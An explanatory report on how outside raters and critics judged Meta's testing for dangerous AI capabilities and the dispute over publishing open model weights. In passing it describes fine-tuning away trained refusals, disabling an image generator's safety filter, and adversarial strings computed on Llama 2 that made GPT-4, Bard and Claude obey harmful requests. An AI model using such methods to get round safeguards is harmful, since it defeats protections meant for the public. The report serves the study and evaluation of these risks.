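# How outside raters and critics judged Meta's testing for dangerous AI capabilities

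## What Meta tested and published, and what outsiders graded

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large AI models that can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Such models might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, so developers test for these abilities before release. Since 2023, academics, non-profit groups and independent analysts have judged how well Meta does this testing. They have often, but not always, ranked it near the bottom of the developers they compared. In the best-known comparison, the AI Safety Index, a panel of experts convened by the non-profit Future of Life Institute gives companies letter grades. Meta ranked last of six companies in the first edition, in December 2024, and sixth of eight a year later, then rose to fourth of nine in July 2026.

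Many of these judgements mix two disputes, one over Meta's testing and one over its practice of publishing its Llama models for anyone to download. Some critics of the testing would have opposed that practice however well Meta tested.

### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The cheapest kind is a set of exam questions, on a subject such as virology, that a program can grade. Other evaluations give the model a task, such as a "capture the flag" challenge borrowed from hacking competitions, in which it has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a string of text hidden there.

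An uplift study measures people instead. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a policy document from April 2026, defines it as an experiment that compares people who have the model with a control group who have only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and already available AI models. The difference between the groups estimates marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If the control group can use last year's AI models, the study will show uplift only if the new model helps people more than those models do, not just more than a search engine does.

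A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out, an effort called elicitation. In its 2026 framework, Meta commits to giving models suitable software tools and ample computation, and to reading the transcripts for failures that a small change would fix. It may also test a version that lacks the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

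The number of attempts can decide a result. Meta's cyber testing starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, and the score is the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the score is 1 − (1 − p)^10, so a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts scores about 75%, which is Meta's cut-off. If a model stays below 75% in every category of simple challenge, Meta concludes that the model's cyber risk is "moderate or lower" and need not test further. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high", holds back the deployment and tests it on realistic attacks, such as taking over a network of several machines with standard defences.

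Evaluations are one part of a risk assessment, which also includes choosing threats, interpreting the results and deciding whether to release the model. Under the 2026 framework, Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, first work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Testers then evaluate the model, typically before it has safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level. If that level requires safeguards, engineers add and test them. One of the two executives then approves the model, asks for more testing or demands further safeguards.

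A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous AI capabilities. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which that policy requires safeguards or forbids release. External testing is evaluation by people outside the company, usually before release. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, did some of the external testing for Muse Spark, the model Meta launched in April 2026.

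### Open release and fine-tuning

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can filter the answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and its filters and monitoring do not cover copies that run on other people's machines.

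Anyone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material. Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills and remove its refusals. If a model on a company's servers reliably declines to discuss nerve agents, that refusal is a real obstacle to most users. But someone who downloads a model can train the refusal away, so testers need to know how capable the model would be after a determined person had worked on it.

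Meta accepts this in the 2026 framework. For a closed deployment, its testers assume an adversary who can only send requests, including "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For an open release, or a service that lets customers fine-tune, they also assume an adversary who retrains the model. In those cases Meta commits to training the model on the dangerous subject to try to find the upper limit of its ability. The company left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Muse Spark on the grounds that users had no access to the weights.

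OpenAI has run a test of this kind on gpt-oss, its downloadable model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, described how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology they trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating a threat, and for hacking they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its own "High" level for biological risk. Such a result gives a developer firmer evidence than the behaviour of the unaltered model. However, it depends on the fine-tuners' effort and methods, and someone with better methods could later make the same model more capable.

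### Meta's publications, 2023 to 2026

The documents that outsiders had to work from appeared in this order.

- July 2023, the Llama 2 paper. Meta published it together with the model's weights, and reported that it had tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings marginal.
- July 2024, the Llama 3 paper. Again the weights were public, and this time Meta described two uplift studies, one on hacking and one on planning a chemical or biological attack. It reported no significant uplift in either.
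- 3 February 2025, the Frontier AI Framework. In this first safety framework Meta (2025) set thresholds for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and stated that it intended to go on releasing models openly.
- April 2025, Llama 4. Meta published the weights, without evaluation results comparable to the two uplift studies of 2024.
- 7 April 2026, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It replaced the 2025 document, added the risk of humans losing control of an AI system, and committed Meta to publishing a "preparedness report" with each release of a frontier model. In Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which appeared the next day, the company wrote that the standards cover open and closed models alike.
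- 28 April 2026, the Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report. Meta had announced it on 8 April; the document, more than 150 pages long, carries the later date and explains why the company judged the model's remaining risks acceptable once it had added safeguards.

Meta's later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a variant that coordinates several AI agents while working out an answer. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, covers an updated version of Muse Spark.

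The main Llama models from Llama 2 to Llama 4 all had public weights. Muse Spark did not, and The Decoder, in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, described it as the company's first AI model without them. Meta returned to open release on 10 August 2026 with a small model, its first since Llama 4 sixteen months earlier, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Muse Glimmer* (2026). On 15 October it published the weights of a far larger model, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls Muse Spark Open. These are the weights of version 1.2, not of the April model, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. The same announcement mentions software support for fine-tuning them.

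These dates affect what the ratings mean. When analysts graded Meta in 2024 and 2025, it gave its leading models away. Those grades do not cover Muse Spark, which Meta kept on its own servers, or the 2026 framework.

### What a rating can grade

A rater may grade a company's tests, the results it disclosed, its written policy, or its general conduct. A low grade on one of these is weak evidence about the others, and Meta's record includes cases where they did not match.

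Meta ran the Llama 3 uplift studies about half a year before it had a safety framework. In the summer of 2024, an outside rater would have found no framework to grade but could have graded two experiments with human participants. Even a published framework may reveal little about how a particular model was tested. Meta wrote in the 2025 version that it had no fixed set of evaluations for every model and would choose them according to the model's capabilities and the latest research. That is reasonable in a young field, but it means that nobody could tell from the policy alone which tests Llama 4 underwent.

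Meta's Muse Spark report describes extensive checks of ordinary content safety, a subject separate from catastrophic risk, but gives no figures for them. Meta also withholds the full list of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because, it says, publishing the list would weaken them. A rater who grades disclosure can mark the company down for the missing figures, but that grade doesn't measure the quality of the tests. An outsider who has only public documents often cannot tell whether Meta skipped a test or ran it without publishing it.

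A disclosure grade could also change within weeks without any new testing, because Meta may publish a full report after it launches a model. The 2026 framework commits Meta to publishing each preparedness report "in a timely manner" in connection with the deployment. When Meta launched its Muse Wonder models in October 2026, it promised in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available soon. A shorter model card already included assessments of cyber, chemical and biological misuse and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

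General conduct includes a company's lobbying, its treatment of employees who raise concerns and its announced plans for more powerful systems. These may affect whether the public should trust a developer, but they do not show whether its biology test was well designed. An index that averages conduct with testing can raise or lower a company's overall grade for reasons unrelated to its evaluations.

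### Two questions for sorting the criticisms

Criticisms can be sorted into four kinds by asking whether each would still hold if Meta offered the same model only through its own servers, and whether it would still hold if the assessment were flawless. The examples in the table are about an imaginary developer.

| Kind of criticism | Holds if the model stays on the developer's servers? | Holds if the assessment is flawless? | Invented example |
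|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment quality | Yes | No | The testers gave the model one attempt at each hacking task and no tools. |
| Open release itself | No | Yes | The developer cannot recall the weights if someone finds a new way to misuse them. |
| An assessment that ignores what open release makes possible | No | No | The developer tested only the version that refuses, then published weights that anyone can retrain. |
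| Company conduct | Yes | Yes | The company campaigned against a law on reporting AI accidents. |

Here, a "flawless" assessment is one that covers the right threats, brings out the model's full ability under the conditions of the planned release, judges the results against sensible thresholds, and gives outsiders enough detail to check the work. Complaints about unpublished results or badly drawn thresholds therefore count as complaints about assessment quality. Even a flawless assessment can leave uncertainty about what people will manage to do with the weights in later years, so someone could still object to open release.

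A developer criticized for testing only the version of its model that refuses harmful requests could answer the criticism without closing the model, by fine-tuning a copy, testing that copy and acting on the result. This criticism is the one most easily mistaken for an objection to open release, because the problem arises when someone downloads the weights. Testing cannot answer the separate complaint that published weights cannot be recalled.

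Some criticisms contain two claims that need separate answers. "Meta published the weights without publishing its test results" is partly about disclosure, which would be a fault in a closed model too, and partly about taking an irreversible step on little evidence. The questions also cover only whether a criticism would still apply to a closed model, and the same fault may be more serious in a model that anyone can download.

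Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its Muse Spark assessment. That was consistent with the threat it had chosen to study, since the model's weights stayed with the company. The same omission in an assessment of Muse Spark Open would clearly ignore what open release makes possible. Meta said that it gave the open model extra safety training because people can modify it, and that the model met the company's release criteria, as Mint reported in *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026). Safety training alone would not settle whether the open model could be made dangerous, because further training may undo it. Answering that would require testing the weights after someone had deliberately retrained them for harm, and Meta's April 2026 framework already commits it to capability training of that kind before it releases a model's weights.

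## Early scores from Cambridge and Stanford

In October 2023 a team led from Stanford University ranked Meta first of ten AI companies for transparency. That autumn, a group writing for Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ranked it last of six for its safety policy. Both groups compared companies' statements about themselves with a checklist and did not test any models. Publishing model weights raised Meta's score on Stanford's checklist and seems to have lowered its score on the one the Cambridge group applied.

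### The Cambridge review of summit policies

On 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of 42 recommended practices in nine categories. Six companies published their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared each policy with the list in what they called a rapid review.

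Fifteen researchers took part, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting and language model security. They gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it "maybe" met and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The percentages are shares of a maximum of 84 points, so Meta's 48% corresponds to about 40 points and Google DeepMind's 75% to 63. That gap is equivalent to fully meeting eleven or twelve practices instead of failing them.

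Scorers gave half credit when they were unsure whether a company followed a practice, so the percentage is not the share of practices that it followed. A policy that left them unsure about all 42 practices would have earned 50%, slightly more than Meta's did. The scores also depended on what each company chose to write down. Anthropic lost points mainly on data audits, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about user data.

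| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published policy on scaling up capabilities |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Policy on scaling not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
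| Meta | 48% | F | Securing model weights; preventing and monitoring misuse |

Meta scored well in the category on research into AI risks, but this did little to set it apart, since all six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded this practice too broadly.

The reviewers linked the points Meta lost to its stance on open release. They quoted the government's view that a company that publishes its model weights gives up many ways of preventing misuse, though it can still try to enforce the licence.

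If Meta had kept its models on its own servers, it could have monitored users and earned many of the missing points without changing its evaluations. The reviewers' reasons for its low score are therefore mostly objections to open release. Some of the loss may still have been avoidable, because even an open developer can take some steps against misuse. The government also saw value in open access to low-risk models, which lets more people examine them. Whether Meta's missing controls mattered thus depended partly on how dangerous its models were, but each practice was worth two points regardless of what a company's models could do.

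Meta and four of the other five companies had no safety framework in 2023. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly for lacking one, so this does not explain why they finished so far ahead of Meta. All six companies also failed on preparing to roll back or withdraw a model quickly after serious misuse, even though most of them controlled access to their models and could have done so.

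The reviewers' comments on Meta do not mention its dangerous capability evaluations. Co-author Zach Stein-Perlman examined those evaluations in his own later reviews.

### Stanford's hundred indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as Llama, that other products run on. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues launched it in October 2023 and published further editions in May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no tests of whether a company discloses a particular fact about its main model, the resources used to build it, or how people use it.

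*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company one point or none for each indicator and adds up the points. Two team members scored each indicator independently, agreed in 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Meta earned one point for stating that training Llama 4 had produced an estimated 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, the same as it would have earned for publishing the results of its risk evaluations.

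Developers earn the points for disclosing a practice, even a bad one. A developer can earn the point for risk thresholds by publishing them or by admitting that it has none. It can earn the point for outside testing before release by stating that nobody outside the company tested the model. The AI Safety Index panel, by contrast, grades the practices themselves.

| Edition | Meta's model | Meta's score | Average | Meta's place |
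|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2 | 54 | 37 | First of 10 |
| May 2024 | Llama 2 | 60 | 58 | Third among the nine companies that reappeared in 2025 (14 took part) |
| December 2025 | Llama 4 | 31 | 41 | Ninth of 13 |

*Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts Meta's Llama 2 at the top of the 2023 ranking. Developers of open models generally did well that year, often because they disclosed more about data, labour and computing power. According to Wan and colleagues, all ten companies were opaque about subjects including risks and safeguards. Meta's first place was therefore weak evidence about its testing for dangerous capabilities.

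For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to write their own reports, which could include previously unpublished facts. The average score rose by 21 points but Meta's rose by only six, so Meta's lead over the average shrank from 17 points to two.

The 2025 paper gives Meta 28 points and eighth place in one passage but 31 points in another. The correct score is 31, because the indicator scores in the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) add up to 31, and the published average works out only with that number. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored 32 according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so Meta ranks ninth.

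### Scores on risks and safeguards

Ten of the 2025 indicators directly concern a model's risks and the developer's measures against them. Meta earned one of the ten possible points.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Model mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 3 |
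| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI scored four points more than Meta overall but six more on these ten indicators. Google scored no higher than Meta on the five about risks.

Meta received its point for listing the risks it had considered. In its answer, Meta quoted the Llama 4 model card, the technical summary published with the model. According to the card, Meta ran expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks. It also tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks and find and exploit weaknesses in software. Meta concluded in the card that the models do not introduce risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", but it included no test scores in its answer to support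 this.

For the indicator on risk evaluation, Meta submitted a passage from its 2025 Frontier AI Framework on how it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. The scorers gave it no point because the passage described a procedure and contained no results. They wanted precise measurements for most of the risks a developer had listed. Meta disclosed nothing on six of the other eight indicators, including those on whether anyone outside the company had tested Llama 4 before release and how much its safeguards had reduced the risks. Outsiders could not check the conclusion in the model card, whether or not Meta had done this work.

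Meta earned another point, under a separate heading, for publishing risk thresholds in its Frontier AI Framework. Seven of the 13 companies had published such thresholds. The scorers checked that the thresholds existed and would lead to action, but did not judge whether Meta had set them at sensible levels. Ratings by the non-profit SaferAI came closer to addressing that question.

Open release raised Meta's total score but not its score on risk assessment. Meta received a point for the indicator on open weights by linking to the page where people can download Llama, but none for the indicator on risk evaluation. The scorers also gave Meta the point for free researcher credits, because researchers don't need credits for a model they can download, and the point for showing users a model's intermediate output, because anyone who runs Llama can see all of it. When asked how fast the model ran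 on specified hardware, Meta answered that any developer could measure it, but the scorers did not give it a point for that answer.

Open weights scored poorly in Cambridge's assessment under a practice heading that included "securing model weights". Stanford also had an indicator on preventing the theft of weights, but a developer could earn the point just by stating that it took no such measures. Meta made no statement, so it did not receive the point.

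Five of the 13 companies had published the weights of their main models, and on average they outscored the other eight. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, averaged about 30 points. Four members of the team warned in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) that open weights do not guarantee transparency about risk assessment. Meta later withheld the weights of Muse Spark but published a long safety report.

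A high score on the risk indicators would not prove that a company tests well for dangerous capabilities, because a company could apparently earn full marks with tests of ordinary content safety. IBM earned all five points, and the results that Wan and colleagues quote from its report cover explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal data. None of these categories is devoted to weapons or hacking.

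### Meta's replies to the Stanford team

Meta took part in the 2025 edition and wrote its own report, as six other companies did, so a refusal to cooperate does not explain Meta's low score. The team then sent all 13 companies provisional scores, which they could dispute or answer with new information. Companies' totals rose by almost ten points on average during this stage. The Cambridge review describes no comparable exchange with the companies.

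The Stanford team asked which safeguards Meta built into Llama 4 in the later stages of training. Meta wrote that it had applied "a range of techniques", including safety data, and in an updated answer it added a description of Llama Guard, a separate model it offers for checking requests and answers for harmful content. The scorers found the statement about training too vague. They also rejected Llama Guard as an answer because it filters a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself.

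Someone who downloads Llama 4 can run it without Llama Guard. The scorers did credit Llama Guard under other indicators, as a tool Meta provides for developers and businesses.

### Why Meta's score halved

Meta's score fell 29 points between 2024 and 2025, partly because the company disclosed less. It published no technical report for Llama 4. The Llama 2 report had listed the kinds of harmful request Meta wanted its model to handle, such as requests for help with terrorism or for unqualified medical advice, and Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4. Meta had earlier said that it used 16,000 processors of a named type, but in 2025 it gave the type and the total hours of computation without the number of processors. It also stopped disclosing the stages of training, the objective of each stage and the instructions it gave to people who create training data.

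The scoring also changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging earlier ones. Some standards rose. In earlier editions a company could earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. To show that outsiders could reproduce an evaluation, it now had to publish the code and prompts. On risk, the team asked companies to list all the dangers they had considered and all the safeguards trained into the model, and to explain which safeguard addressed which danger. The team also added two indicators on evaluation by outsiders.

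Other companies' scores give a rough idea of how much the new method contributed to Meta's 29-point fall. The median change among the nine companies in both editions was a loss of five or six points. IBM, which had been four points ahead of Meta in 2024, gained 31 under the new indicators. The change of method alone is therefore unlikely to explain Meta's fall, particularly as Meta had also stopped disclosing some information it once disclosed. But the new indicators may have lowered some companies' scores more than others. Meta's largest loss, 13 points, came in the part of the index about the model itself, where the team had rewritten the indicators on risks and safeguards. It lost eight points in each of the other two parts.

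Because of their timing, the editions also missed the most relevant experiments Meta had published by then. The May 2024 edition scored Llama 2 and the December 2025 edition scored Llama 4. No edition scored Llama 3, which Meta had used in its two uplift studies.

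## The objection to releasing model weights, and the replies

The Cambridge reviewers gave Meta a low mark mostly because a developer that publishes its weights gives up many ways of preventing misuse. More than four months earlier, two US senators had made the same argument in a letter to Meta, in which they also complained about its testing.

### The senators' letter of June 2023

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, its first Llama model, for download to researchers it had approved. Within days the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy it. On 6 June the two senior members of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023).

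The senators complained that Meta seemed not to have done any meaningful risk assessment. They found few details of testing in the model card and research paper apart from measurements of bias, and they pointed to the fuller documents OpenAI had issued for ChatGPT and GPT-4. This complaint would have applied equally to a closed model, and Meta could have answered it by producing an assessment.

They objected separately to the release, and no test result could have answered this objection. They argued that a company can change a model on its own servers when abuse appears, whereas criminals will always have access to a published one.

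The leak connected the two complaints. Meta had not planned to give everyone the weights, so an assessment of what approved researchers might do would have missed the main danger. The senators therefore asked what Meta had done to assess the likelihood and consequences of the model spreading further. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own servers, and whether it had guidelines on when a model was too capable to release. Meta published thresholds for that decision twenty months later, in its Frontier AI Framework.

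The senators had little evidence of serious harm. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built from it, after it gave false and troubling answers. LLaMA would also write a message from a swindler posing as someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators feared fraud, malware and harassment, and did not mention biological or chemical weapons. They acknowledged that open models help outsiders find weaknesses and can keep a few corporations from dominating the field.

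Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI, and Meta reaffirmed its commitment to what it called open science. Meta released Llama 2 the next month. The weapons tests in the Llama 2 paper partly addressed the senators' complaint about testing, but the release went further than the one they had objected to.

### Why some researchers would hold models back

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the objection in detail. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the Cambridge review, was a co-author. The paper focuses on models capable enough to cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

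They start from the fact that a developer cannot undo a release. If someone discovers a dangerous use, the developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Users of ordinary software have a reason to install updates, because the updates protect them. But a safety update to an AI model often removes one of the model's abilities, so even harmless users may prefer the old version, and malicious users will.

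Users can also remove the safeguards. Seger and colleagues reported that anyone could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Removing trained refusals takes more work because it requires fine-tuning. Access to weights may even help attackers target closed models. Researchers used Llama 2 and another open model to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

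The next step in the argument is that a model may gain new abilities after release. Other people can fine-tune it or connect it to tools, as ChemCrow's makers did when they gave a language model 17 chemistry programs. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that adding a dangerous skill is harder than deleting a filter, because it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. But it is still far cheaper than building a model. They estimated that the largest Llama 2 model had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that tested as safe on their own servers will stay safe after release.

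Supporters of openness often reply that publishing software makes it more secure, because more people look for flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues answered with an analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of when publication favours defenders over attackers. With software, attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, a patch usually fixes it completely, and automatic updates spread the patch. With AI, developers often cannot locate the cause of a dangerous behaviour inside the model, and their fixes tend to be partial. Some defences also require changes to society, which take longer than a patch. The authors tentatively concluded that openness would increasingly favour attackers.

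From this they concluded that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They said developers should assess a model more thoroughly before an open release than before a closed one, and should let testers fine-tune it. Developers should also consider releasing it in stages or giving researchers controlled access, which would preserve some of the benefits of an open release. They said governments should enforce such precautions through liability or regulation where the stakes are high enough, but warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

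Seger and colleagues did not claim that Llama 2 or any other existing model was too risky to publish. They did not predict how risky the next generation would be, but they thought it prudent to assume that it could pose extreme risks. Whether their argument applies to a later Meta model depends on what that model can do after someone fine-tunes or otherwise modifies it. A company cannot find this out if it leaves fine-tuning out of its tests, as Zach Stein-Perlman later complained that Meta did. Better testing would close that gap, but it would not remove the objection entirely.

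### How much risk a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) accepted most of these premises. Its 25 authors included several members of the team behind Stanford's transparency index and one person from Meta, Joelle Pineau.

They disagreed about what the premises prove. A language model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but so does the internet, and two studies had found that access to a model did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. Finding information also might not be the main obstacle. In their view, only marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond that of closed models and other tools, counts as an argument against open release.

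Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for establishing this and applied them to two cases.

| Step | Automated search for software weaknesses | Faked sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, acting alone, in small groups or for a state | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances and public figures |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already produce such images |
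| Describe existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images, but the software has spread widely |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images and documented victims; fine-tuned models demand little skill |
| Ask how easily society could defend itself | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Controlling the models is hardly feasible, since many run on a phone; action against specialised versions is |
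| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep investing and keep their advantage as models improve | People will go on misusing models already in circulation |

They judged the marginal risk low for finding software weaknesses and considerable for the images, so the framework can count against open release. However, their judgement on software weaknesses dates from 2024 and relied on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

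Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it does not show on its own that open models make society less safe. It also does not show that they are harmless, so a company could not cite the missing evidence as proof that its own release was safe. Meta tried to supply evidence for the fourth step with its two Llama 3 uplift studies, which appeared that July.

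The result of such an analysis depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. Suppose an open model and a closed one are equally good at writing malware. The open model then adds nothing to what the closed one can do. But the closed model's developer may block the request or close the account, so the open model may still help people who couldn't get that help from the closed one. The number of such people depends on how well the developer's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that such safeguards work well.

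Comparing each model only with the latest alternative can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each of five successive open models raised an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous model, a reviewer who tolerates increases of up to a quarter would approve all five. Yet the attacker's chance would have risen to about two and a half times its original level, for example from 2% to about 5%. Someone who wants to limit the total risk has to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest alternative.

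The authors also acknowledged that the framework has no way of weighing risks against benefits, does not account for dangers nobody has yet thought of, and leaves out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. The omission of unforeseen dangers matters most here. Seger and colleagues objected to irreversible release largely because they expected people to discover new uses afterwards, which a comparison made on the day of release cannot include.

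Researchers were still describing both problems more than two years later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and proprietary models, and that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow. It proposes defining in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation, and reserving the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

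### The US government's advice in July 2024

President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) sought public comment in February 2024 and completed the report that July. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covered models with both civilian and dangerous uses.

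NTIA asked what open weights add to the risks of AI in general, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights. Its fact sheet limited that advice to "currently available systems" (NTIA, 2024), and its press release advised only against "immediately restricting" weights (NTIA, 2024). The agency wanted the government to watch for emerging risks and prepare possible responses. It also recommended encouraging standards and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures, according to the Benton Institute's summary in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

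According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA wrote that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits of open models would be "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict perfectly how models would perform. NTIA did not claim to have shown that open models were safe, and it admitted to having "relatively little insight" into future models.

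Neither NTIA nor Seger and colleagues proposed withholding the models of their day, but they disagreed about what to do while the evidence was poor. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to establish before release that the benefits outweighed the risks, and governments to step in if developers did not. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence first and restrict later if necessary. NTIA's approach avoids giving up real benefits because of a risk that may never appear. But the evidence may come from a model that everyone already has, and restrictions could then affect only later models.

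NTIA's advice was also about government restrictions. Meta still needed to test its models, and the advice is not evidence of how well the company had tested Llama 3.

### The case for openness, and Meta's changing position

The main arguments for open release concern more than safety. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that open release lets more people decide how AI should behave, helps businesses adapt models without handing over private data, and lets researchers repeat experiments on a model that no company can retire. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024) cited benefits to public safety, competition, and US geopolitical interests.

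Seger and colleagues thought that some of these benefits were smaller than they looked. Few people outside large companies can afford to build the most advanced models, and the original developer can adopt whatever outsiders make from its open ones. They also pointed out that the decision to publish has great consequences, and that a single company makes it for everyone.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the best-known advocates of open models and argued publicly that restricting them would leave a few companies in control of AI. The senators noted in 2023 that he had also called open models key to Meta's commercial success, and they used the remark to question Meta's description of LLaMA's spread as a leak.

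In July 2024, the week before NTIA reported, Zuckerberg argued in a letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), doubters suspected another motive: Meta had come late to AI and could weaken its rivals by giving a powerful model away. They may have been right, but that would not make the letter's arguments false.

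A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a July 2025 note quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", though he still believed that a free society should give people as much power as possible. This was close to what Seger and colleagues had asked for, which was to decide whether to release each model according to its risks. In April 2026, Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark. Safety may not have been the main reason, since Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributed the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4.

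By 10 August 2026, when Meta published the small model Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg was again arguing for openness. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* he described a balance of power as the foundation of safety. He wrote that if only one person had a superhuman ability to break into computers, that person could enter almost any system, but if everyone had it, they would use it to repair their systems and all would become more secure. He called for lower US barriers to open models, mainly restrictions on training data and on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He also warned that any policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could help foreign competitors.

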